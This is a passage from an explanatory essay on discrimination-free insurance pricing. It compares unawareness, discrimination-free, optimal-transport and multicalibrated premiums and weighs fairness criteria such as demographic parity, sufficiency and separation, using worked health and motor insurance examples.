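The discrimination-free price depends on each group's cost at each value of X, including rare combinations. For smokers, it gives men's cost a weight of 55%, although the portfolio has only four claims from men who smoke. A fifth such claim would raise the discrimination-free price for smokers by €23, but the unawareness price by only €6.

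Some combinations of sex and rating factor don't exist. Lindholm and colleagues give the example of a rating factor for education with the level "girls' college". No man has such a degree, so there are no data on what men with one would cost to insure. The insurer can drop the factor, or it can assume that the difference in cost between women and men is the same at every college, which it can't check.

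The accuracy of a discrimination-free price also depends on the model used to calculate it. Lindholm and colleagues simulated health claims that included childbirth costs for women between 20 and 40. A neural network given each customer's sex assigned these costs correctly. When they withheld sex, the network predicted higher childbirth costs for smokers, because most of the smokers were women. A simple regression model that included sex could not capture the jump in costs between 20 and 40, and its discrimination-free prices poorly matched the true ones. Those prices were still free of proxying within that model, so a tariff can avoid proxying and still misprice people badly for other reasons.

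### When only some customers have stated their group

An insurer needs data on S to fit the model, and it often has them for only part of the portfolio. The simplest solution is to fit the model to those customers and ignore the rest, which wastes most of the claims data. Lindholm, Richman and colleagues (2022), in *A Multi-Task Network Approach for Calculating Discrimination-Free Insurance Prices*, propose a neural network that learns from everyone. It takes only the permitted factors as input and produces three kinds of output:

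- what the customer would cost as a member of each group
- the probability that the customer belongs to each group
- the average of those costs, weighted by the probabilities, which is the unawareness premium

For customers whose group the insurer knows, training compares the predicted cost for that group with the actual claims, and the predicted probabilities with the actual group. For all customers, it compares the weighted average cost with the claims. Customers of unknown sex therefore still help train the network, because the weighted average of their two possible costs has to fit their claims. Once the network is trained, the insurer can price new customers without asking for their sex.

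Lindholm and colleagues tested this on 100,000 simulated policies. When they knew everyone's sex, an ordinary network was slightly more accurate. Once they knew it for fewer than half the customers, the new network gave better discrimination-free prices. With 70% of the labels missing at random, its error was 0.30, compared with 0.55 for an ordinary network trained only on the labelled policies. (These are thousandths of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another.)

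The new network's advantage grew when the gaps in the data were not random. In one test, 90% of smokers aged 45 or under had no recorded sex, compared with 70% of other customers. The ordinary network's error rose to 0.93, while the new network's rose only to 0.38. Four in five of these young smokers were women, so women made up only 40.3% of the customers whose sex was recorded. The new network estimated the share of women among all customers at 44.9%, and the true figure was 45%.

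In the same simulation, the discrimination-free premium lost 25% more accuracy relative to the best-estimate premium than the unawareness premium did, so most of the loss came from ignoring sex rather than removing proxies. The method can fill in missing labels, but no network can make up for a group that has few members in the portfolio.

### When the recorded group is deliberately unreliable

Customers may be more willing to state their group if nobody can be sure that their recorded answer is true. Randomised response, a survey technique from the 1960s, creates this doubt by changing some answers at random. *Discrimination-Free Insurance Pricing with Privatized Sensitive Attributes* (Zhang, Liu and Shi, 2026) combines it with a trusted third party, which holds the altered answers, receives rating factors and claims from the insurer, and sends back prices.

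Suppose each recorded sex in the health portfolio is correct with a probability of 80%. On average, the smokers' records would then look like this:

| | Policy-years | Claims | Cost per policy-year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded as women | 111.2 | 26.4 | €237 |
| Recorded as men | 45.8 | 9.6 | €210 |

The recorded men seem to cost €210 instead of €167 because more than half of them are really women. But anyone who knows the 80% can undo the mixing:

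- men's true exposure: (0.8 × 45.8 − 0.2 × 111.2) / 0.6 = 24
- men's true claims: (0.8 × 9.6 − 0.2 × 26.4) / 0.6 = 4

This recovers the correct €167 without revealing any individual's sex. Zhang and colleagues apply the same kind of correction while training the pricing model, so their method works with many types of model.

Dividing by 0.6 magnifies chance errors. If a share r of the records is correct, the divisor is 2r − 1, which is 0.8 for a share of 90%, 0.6 for 80% and 0.4 for 70%. At 50% the records are pure noise and the divisor is zero. Zhang and colleagues saw the same pattern in a simulation with 5,000 policies. Accuracy fell only mildly when the share of correct records went from 90% to 80%, but more sharply when it went from 80% to 70%.

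If nobody knows the share, the third party has to estimate it, and guessing too low does more harm than guessing too high. In the example, assuming 90% would put the cost of men who smoke at €199, while assuming 70% would give an impossible −3 policy-years of smoking men in the portfolio.

Zhang and colleagues mention groups inferred from other data as another source of noisy records. But their correction assumes that errors are unrelated to the customer's rating factors and claims. This makes it safe for noise added on purpose, but not when American auditors infer race from names and addresses, because their errors depend on where a person lives, which is usually also a rating factor.

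### Making the price insensitive to the group

Miao and Pesenti (2026) define discrimination differently in *Discrimination-Insensitive Pricing*. They call a price free of discrimination if a small change in the protected variable would leave the price the same. Their method calculates the price from the probability distribution that meets this condition and is otherwise as close as possible to the real one. The method does not solve the problem of missing data, because the model of claims still includes the protected variable.

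Miao and Pesenti also require that expected claims for each set of permitted factors stay the same, to avoid cross-subsidies, so their method cannot change a pure premium. For the health portfolio, any solution it finds is the unawareness premium of €229 and €176, in which the permitted factors still act as proxies for the sensitive variable. They leave indirect discrimination to future research.

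The method can make a difference when the premium includes a loading for risk. In the paper's numerical example, the price is the expected claim plus a fifth of the average claim in the worst 10% of cases. The new premium rose faster with the customer's riskiness than the best-estimate premiums did, and for the riskiest customers it exceeded even the best-estimate premium for men, the more expensive sex. The paper also compares the new premium with a discrimination-free premium, but its formula for the latter weights the groups by P(S = s | X), which reintroduces the proxying.

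A more basic difficulty is that sex can't change by 1%. Miao and Pesenti code women as −1 and men as +1 and smooth the values in between. In a simple linear model without the requirement on expected claims, the price is insensitive to sex when the average code is zero, which means equal weights for women and men. With women coded as 0 and men as 1, an average of zero would mean treating everyone as a woman. The choice of code is arbitrary, so it shouldn't affect what counts as a fair price.

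### Better data on the risk itself

The discrimination-free premium reduces proxying but increases mispricing. Better rating factors can reduce both by shrinking Δ(X), the source of both.

Mileage is the standard example. Suppose women drive 10,000 kilometres a year and men 15,000, both average one claim per 100,000 kilometres, and a claim costs €1,000. If half the customers are women and the insurer doesn't know how far anyone drives, everybody pays €125. Women then overpay by €25 and men underpay by €25. If the insurer charges one cent per kilometre, both errors disappear. Men still pay €50 more on average, but a woman who drives as far as a man pays the same as he does.

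Two studies of telematics suggest that something like this happens in practice. Ayuso, Guillén and Pérez-Marín (2016), in *Telematics and Gender Discrimination*, followed young drivers with pay-as-you-drive policies. Sex helped to predict how long they went without causing an accident, but its effect was no longer statistically significant once the model included average distance driven per day. Verbelen, Antonio and Claeskens (2018), in *Unravelling the Predictive Power of Telematics Data in Car Insurance Pricing*, studied a Belgian product for young drivers and found that data from a device in the car improved the prediction of claims and made sex redundant as a rating factor.

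These results are encouraging, particularly because sex matters most in car insurance for young drivers. But an effect that is not statistically significant may still exist, and a small sample makes it easy to miss. The drivers had also agreed to let an insurer record their driving, so they may not be typical. No comparable device exists for health or life insurance, where some of the difference between women and men is biological.

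New data can also close the gap by revealing the customer's sex, which is less welcome because it brings back the sex-based price. A driver's height would partly reveal sex, which is presumably why the European Commission's guidelines rule it out for car insurance.

An insurer can tell the two cases apart by adding sex to a model of claims that already contains the new data. If the data explain the difference between women and men, the estimated effect of sex will be close to zero with a small margin of error. If they merely identify women and men, the margin of error will be very large, because few women and men will have similar data to compare.

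Unlike a plain ban, telematics also gives both sexes a reason to drive carefully, because the price depends on how they drive. Lindholm and colleagues point out that unisex prices may make insurance cheaper for more dangerous male drivers and more expensive for safer female ones, which could worsen driving overall. The main drawback of telematics is the loss of privacy, since the insurer learns a great deal about where, when and how people drive.

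### Measuring the gap without charging for it

An insurer that cannot remove the mispricing can still track it by comparing what customers pay with an internal technical premium that accounts for sex. In the health portfolio, men contribute about €6,500 a year to women's claims under the unawareness premium and about €8,800 under the rebalanced discrimination-free premium.

The insurer can use these figures to estimate what a change in its customers would cost. If 100 non-smoking men left, it would lose the €16 that each of them overpays under the unawareness premium, or about €1,600 a year. Under the discrimination-free premium, it would lose about €2,600. The insurer can plan for this in its reserves or raise its general price level before losses build up.

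The insurer can also use the figures to see where better data would be most useful. For example, a large gap among non-smokers would be a reason to look for health factors that distinguish women from men in that group. The insurer can then check whether a new factor narrows the gap.

But measuring the gap doesn't help the men who overpay, and an insurer could use the results against the purpose of the ban. Men are the profitable customers under both tariffs, so the insurer has an incentive to aim its advertising at them, which the European guidelines allow. A regulator that lets insurers monitor the gap should also ask what they do with the results.

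### The paradox of collecting sensitive data

The unawareness premium is the only one of these prices that an insurer can calculate without knowing S. The insurer needs to know the group of at least some customers to remove proxying, to check whether telematics has made sex redundant, or to measure mispricing. Lindholm and colleagues call this an apparent paradox, because a company needs this information to avoid discriminating by it.

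Insurers usually have data on customers' sex already, but data on religion or sexual orientation is much harder to get. Lindholm and colleagues expect customers to find questions about these traits odd and intrusive. Customers may also give false answers, and collecting the data, or measuring how well these traits predict claims, could be open to legal challenge.

The insurer needs data on customers' sex to build the model but not to quote a price, so the paradox is less severe than it first appears. A separate team or an outside body can hold the records, and customers' answers can contain deliberate noise. The weights P* could come from a census instead of the insurer's own customers, although the insurer would then have to rebalance the total premium.

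The records also don't have to cover everyone. A gap as large as the one in the health portfolio, with claims of equal size, takes about 2,300 policy-years to detect with 80% probability. If one customer in ten answered a voluntary survey, a portfolio of 23,000 policy-years would be large enough. This assumes that respondents claim as much as the rest of their group. If members of a minority who don't answer because they distrust insurers also claim less, the survey would overstate what the minority costs and hide part of its overpayment.

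## Which kind of fairness should a premium satisfy?

An insurer that knows S for enough customers can match each group's premiums to its claims, remove the proxying, or make the groups' average premiums equal. In the health portfolio it cannot do all three at once, because women there cost €67 a year more than men. The choice of which to prioritize depends largely on what people think insurance is for.

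### Equal premiums should buy equal cover

In *Fairness and Risk*, Baumann and Loi (2023) defend a weak form of sufficiency, which requires that customers who pay the same premium have the same expected claims, whichever group they belong to. They distinguish three kinds of solidarity. Under chance solidarity, people with similar risks share the cost of bad luck, so drivers without accidents pay for drivers who have them. Under risk solidarity, low-risk people also subsidise high-risk people, and under income solidarity the rich subsidise the poor. All insurance involves chance solidarity. Private insurance, which people buy for their own advantage, usually involves no other kind, and Baumann and Loi limit their argument to that case.

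A customer buys a promise to pay, which is worth the customer's expected claims. If women and men both pay $800 a year but the men's expected claims are twice as high, the men get twice as much cover for their money. Baumann and Loi compare this to a baker who gives men twice as much bread as women for the same price. On this view, smoking men in the health portfolio have a valid complaint about the unawareness premium, because they pay €229 for cover worth €167.

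An older ideal, actuarial fairness, requires each person to pay exactly their own expected cost. But nobody can observe that cost, and any estimate of it depends on how the insurer classifies the person. The estimate for a 30-year-old man, for example, differs depending on whether the insurer groups him by age or by sex. An insurer can, however, measure the average claims of a large group that pays the same premium.

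Baumann and Loi tested this on the French motor data that Denuit and colleagues also used. They left vehicle age out of a Poisson model and found that owners of cars less than ten years old paid too much relative to their claims. Adding vehicle age removed the systematic gap and slightly improved accuracy. This is better evidence that leaving out a variable causes mispricing than the later French study provides, because vehicle age was clearly absent from the first model and present in the second.

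In *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias*, Lippert-Rasmussen challenges the principle behind such tests, arguing that people do not regard a lack of calibration as unfair bias in ordinary settings such as hiring. But insurance customers have a stronger complaint about poor calibration than job applicants do, because they are paying for their expected claims.

The 2023 commentary *Algorithmic Fairness, Risk, and the Dominant Protective Agency* connects Baumann and Loi's argument to Robert Nozick's 1974 attempt to show how a minimal state could arise without violating anyone's rights. In Nozick's account, people buy protection from private agencies, and one agency comes to dominate its territory. The connection is plausible, since an agency that sells protection must decide what to charge customers with different risks. It applies the argument more widely but does not strengthen the premise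 that private insurance needs only chance solidarity.

Pantin (2025), in *Premium Justice*, defends risk-based prices on grounds of equality, arguing that they share the gains from insurance more evenly than a uniform price does. Suppose everybody in the health portfolio would pay up to 25% more than their sex's average claims. Women would then pay up to €284 and men up to €200. At a flat price of €190, women gain €94 and men only €10. If each sex pays its own average cost, women gain €57 and men €40. However, women then pay €67 a year more than men, which is what supporters of equal prices object to.

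### Equal premiums for every group

Demographic parity requires premiums to have the same distribution in every group. Its supporters appeal to risk solidarity. They argue that nobody chooses their sex, ethnicity or genes, so a group should not have to pay more because its members cost more to insure. Health insurance is the most widely accepted example. Baumann and Loi concede that society may have a duty to cover people's health needs, and that the state may make low-risk people contribute. According to *Fairness-Aware Insurance Pricing*, Irish private health insurers charge everyone on the same plan the same premium, whatever their health. The system relies on a scheme that evens out differences in risk between insurers.

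Past injustice is another reason. Lindholm and colleagues give the example of night-time driving data, which may predict accidents well. But in some societies race affects who drives at night, because past discrimination limited where people could live and work. If premiums matched claims perfectly, people would pay for the consequences of that discrimination, and the premiums would still satisfy sufficiency. Lindholm and colleagues still reject demographic parity as a general requirement for insurers, but they recommend monitoring price gaps between groups and trying to understand their causes.

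Baumann and Loi object that demographic parity conflicts with treating like cases alike. Suppose group A has two low-risk members and one high-risk member, while group B has one low-risk member and two high-risk members. If people with the same risk pay the same premium, the two groups can have equal average premiums only if everyone pays the same. A single insurer that charged everyone the same in a competitive market would lose its low-risk customers, so the state would have to force them to buy.

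The example is sound, but Baumann and Loi's conclusion that demographic parity is wrong for private insurance follows mostly from their initial decision to set risk solidarity aside. Their argument therefore cannot persuade someone who thinks car or life insurance should include some risk solidarity. *Reasonable restrictions on underwriting* takes a middle position. It rejects the three main arguments that risk-based premiums are unjust, but defends only a limited right to price by risk because it finds that the usual defences would give insurers much more freedom than most other businesses have.

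### How optimal transport equalises premiums

A flat price satisfies demographic parity but discards everything the insurer knows about risk. Optimal transport keeps some of that information. It is a branch of mathematics about turning one distribution into another with as little movement as possible, like reshaping a pile of soil. Applied to premiums, it works as follows:

1. Calculate each customer's best-estimate premium.
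2. Find the customer's rank within their own group.
3. Look up the best-estimate premium at the same rank in every group.
4. Charge the average of those premiums, weighted by the size of the groups.

In symbols, a member of group s with best-estimate premium μ pays

π = Σ P(S = t) · Fₜ⁻¹(Fₛ(μ))

where the sum runs over all groups t, Fₛ(μ) is the share of group s with a best-estimate premium of at most μ, and Fₜ⁻¹ converts that rank back into a premium in group t. Suppose a portfolio has as many women as men, and each sex has three equally common levels of risk:

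| Rank within own sex | Women's expected claims | Men's expected claims | Both pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | €180 | €120 | €150 |
| Middle | €220 | €160 | €190 |
| Highest | €300 | €200 | €250 |

Women and men now both pay €197 on average, and total premiums still match total claims. Lindholm and colleagues cite a proof that no other price satisfying demographic parity has a smaller mean squared error when best-estimate premiums vary continuously. But a man who costs €200 to insure pays €250, while a woman who costs €220 to insure pays €190.

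In the health portfolio, half the women smoke but only 7% of the men do. To give both sexes the same distribution of premiums, the method therefore has to charge different premiums to customers whose recorded details are identical. It would charge a randomly chosen 54% of non-smoking men €184 and the other 46% €196. A tariff with many rating factors would have fewer customers with identical details, so fewer would be split this way.

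Ranking customers by expected cost also hides the reasons for that cost. In Lindholm and colleagues' example with age as the only rating factor, 30-year-old and 50-year-old women have the same expected claims, 50. The younger women's costs include possible pregnancies, while the older women's come from age alone. The method gives both groups the same discount, although only the pregnancy costs are specific to women.

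An insurer can instead adjust the rating factors before calculating the price. Women in that example are ten years younger than men on average, so the insurer adds five years to every woman's age and takes five off every man's. A woman of 35 and a man of 45 both count as 40 and pay the same. Women between 20 and 40 then share their pregnancy costs with men between 30 and 50.

In a simulation by Lindholm and colleagues, the adjusted price had a mean squared error of 163, compared with 197 for the unawareness premium. It could be more accurate because it uses the customer's sex. When they swapped the average ages of women and men, the adjusted price's error rose to 291, while the unawareness premium's stayed at 197. The gain in accuracy therefore depended on which sex was older.

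### Fairness in how a price is formed

Lindholm and colleagues treat avoiding proxy discrimination as a form of individual fairness, under which a customer's price should not depend on how S is associated with the rating factors in one insurer's portfolio. This restricts how the insurer calculates the price but guarantees nothing about what each group pays. Hinsch (2026), in *Framing Computational Fairness and Non-Discrimination*, makes a similar distinction between procedural fairness and distributive justice, and argues that procedural fairness rests on a single formal criterion. Demographic parity is easier to defend as a claim about distributive justice.

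The age example makes the difference concrete. The discrimination-free premium, which gives women's and men's costs equal weight at every age, equals age plus 5 between 20 and 40, and age minus 5 otherwise. Averaging over the ages of each sex gives:

| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Expected claims | 47.5 | 35.0 |
| Discrimination-free premium | 36.2 | 43.0 |

The tariff contains no proxying, but it violates demographic parity because women pay less than men, even though they cost more. It also violates sufficiency, because among the customers who pay 60, all of whom are 65 years old, women cost the insurer 65 and men 55.

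Even a tariff that nobody would call discriminatory can violate demographic parity. If expected claims equalled age for both sexes, sex would play no part in the price, but men would still pay 10 more on average because they are 10 years older on average.

Demographic parity does not rule out proxying either. Lindholm and colleagues construct a case in which expected claims are 2X₁ − 3S, where S is now a numerical variable. A second factor, X₂, has no effect on claims but is correlated with S. The unawareness premium is X₁ − X₂, which is independent of S and so satisfies demographic parity, but only because the insurer uses X₂ as a proxy for S. Without proxying, the price would be 2X₁, which is correlated with S.

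### Why the criteria conflict

The conflict between demographic parity and sufficiency takes one line to prove. If a premium satisfies both, then

E[Y | S] = E[ E[Y | π, S] | S ] = E[ E[Y | π] | S ] = E[ E[Y | π] ] = E[Y]

The first step always holds. The second uses sufficiency, which means that once the premium is known, the group gives no further information about claims. The third uses demographic parity, which means that premiums have the same distribution in every group, so averaging over them gives the same result for each group. Every group must therefore have the same average claims.

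With the strict form of sufficiency, the same steps work if we replace Y with a variable that is 1 when claims exceed some amount and 0 otherwise. This holds for every amount, so the whole distribution of claims must be independent of the group. Women and men in the health portfolio have different average claims, so no tariff for that portfolio can satisfy both criteria.

Separation, a third criterion from computer science, requires that premiums do not depend on the group among people with the same actual claims. The unawareness premium in the health portfolio also fails this criterion. Among people who claimed, the average premium, weighted by claims, was €204 for women and €180 for men, because more of the women were smokers.

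Separation makes some sense for a yes/no decision such as parole, where people who would not reoffend have a claim to equal treatment. Baumann and Loi consider it absurd for insurance, because insurance exists so that what people pay does not depend on whether they turn out to be lucky. Even premiums equal to each person's true expected cost would generally violate separation if one group had more high-risk members.

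*Algorithmic Fairness and Feasibility* (Erman, Furendal and Möller, 2025) describes results showing that a model cannot fully satisfy both sufficiency and separation except in extraordinary circumstances. Philosophers still debate whether predictive models can avoid unfair discrimination despite this. For insurance, this result matters less than the conflict with demographic parity, because there is little reason to want separation.

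### A multicalibrated tariff based only on sex

The tariff that charges every woman €227 and every man €160, whether or not they smoke, is multicalibrated. But it sets prices by sex alone, which is the kind of stereotyping that discrimination law is meant to prevent. Fairness must therefore require more than multicalibration.

Defenders of multicalibration can reply that it is only a minimum condition. Baumann and Loi call sufficiency a "minimal fairness requirement" and acknowledge that errors for individuals can cancel out within a group. An insurer should therefore choose the most accurate of the multicalibrated tariffs. In the health portfolio, that is the best-estimate premium, which distinguishes smokers from non-smokers within each sex.

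This reply works when the insurer can use both factors, but accuracy is not a reason to reject pricing by sex as such. The sex-only tariff is typically €9 away from the best-estimate premium, while the unawareness premium is €25 away. An insurer that could use only one factor would do better with sex than with smoking on both accuracy and multicalibration. The objection to a sex-only tariff has to rest on a moral principle, such as that nobody should pay more because of their sex, or that people should be able to lower their premiums by changing their behaviour.

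### Which groups, and whose claims?

Multicalibration protects only the groups on the insurer's list, and that list cannot grow indefinitely because each added characteristic leaves fewer claims per group. Five yes/no characteristics define 32 groups. If an insurer splits 100,000 policy-years into these groups and ten premium bands, the average cell has about 310 policy-years, or roughly 60 claims at the health portfolio's frequency. Baumann and Loi conclude that the choice of groups must come from society's moral concerns rather than from the model, and they do not try to decide which groups to include.

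Biased claims data create a different problem, because Baumann and Loi measure what customers receive by what the insurer pays. Their baker would pass the test by selling women half a loaf at half the price. An insurer that wrongly rejects some of the women's claims can also pass, by lowering women's premiums to match.

Equalising prices can also involve direct discrimination. The age adjustment described above treats a woman of 40 as 45 and a man of 40 as 35, so they receive different quotes even though age is the only rating factor and theirs is the same. European law forbids this adjustment when it is based on sex, and it also forbids multicalibration by sex. Lindholm and colleagues construct a price that satisfies demographic parity, separation and sufficiency but depends directly on S, so a tariff can pass all three group tests and still be illegal.

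They do see a possible defence of adjusted factors. The same waist-to-hip ratio can indicate a different health risk in a woman than in a man, so adjusting it for sex could make it a better measure of health. An adjustment that only removes a correlation from one insurer's portfolio has no such justification, and another insurer would need a different adjustment. All insurers could use an adjustment based on the whole market, but the groups' average premiums would then be equal across the market and not necessarily within each company.

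### Trading the criteria off against each other

*Fairness-Aware Insurance Pricing* tests whether an insurer can find a good compromise by optimising for several criteria at once. It compares pricing methods on two sets of motor policies, with sex as the sensitive variable. These are the results for boosted trees on the larger set, which has 100,000 policies:

| Method | Prediction error | Women's average premium as a share of men's | Sensitivity to small differences | Estimated effect of sex |
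|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-estimate premium | 459.1 | 0.74 | 1,398 | −20.0 |
| Unawareness premium | 462.4 | 0.89 | 1,400 | 1.1 |
| Rating factors adjusted for sex | 465.8 | 0.95 | 1,391 | −6.2 |
| Discrimination-free premium | 461.3 | 0.88 | 1,363 | 1.3 |
| Optimal transport | 461.3 | 0.89 | 1,368 | 4.8 |
| Claims adjusted for sex | 462.9 | 0.89 | 1,316 | 0.1 |
| Combined method | 462.7 | 0.94 | 1,272 | −1.0 |

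The fourth column measures how much premiums differ between customers with nearly identical rating factors. The last column estimates how much a customer's sex changes the premium, other things being equal. The combined method blends the two models that adjust rating factors and claims. A search algorithm tries many blends and keeps those that no other blend beats on every criterion. The study then picks one of these, weighting accuracy, equal average premiums and low sensitivity at 30% each and the effect of sex at 10%.

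No method is best on everything. The combined method ranks first only on sensitivity to small differences, and different weights could have led to a different choice. The algorithm can find the available compromises, but someone still has to decide how much weight to give each kind of fairness.

The loss of accuracy looks small, since the worst error is only 1.5% above the best. But the ranking is unreliable, because the discrimination-free premium has a lower error than the unawareness premium, which could not happen if both models had estimated expected claims perfectly. The optimal transport result is even stranger, because that method should bring the ratio of average premiums close to 1. The ratio of 0.89 probably reflects how the study applied the method rather than a limit of the method itself.

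The claim that the combined method sets prices without using sex is also doubtful. One of its two models replaces each rating factor with the difference between the customer's value and the average for the customer's sex. The insurer cannot calculate that difference for a new customer without knowing the customer's sex.

More importantly, the study does not measure sufficiency. The best-estimate premiums suggest that women in this portfolio cost about a quarter less to insure than men. Raising women's average premium from 74% to 94% of men's therefore moves the tariff towards demographic parity by charging women more relative to their claims. The study finds that under several of the methods, young women pay more than their best-estimate premium and young men pay less. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (Baumann, 2025) likewise identifies cases where constraints meant to improve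 fairness leave some subgroups significantly worse off.
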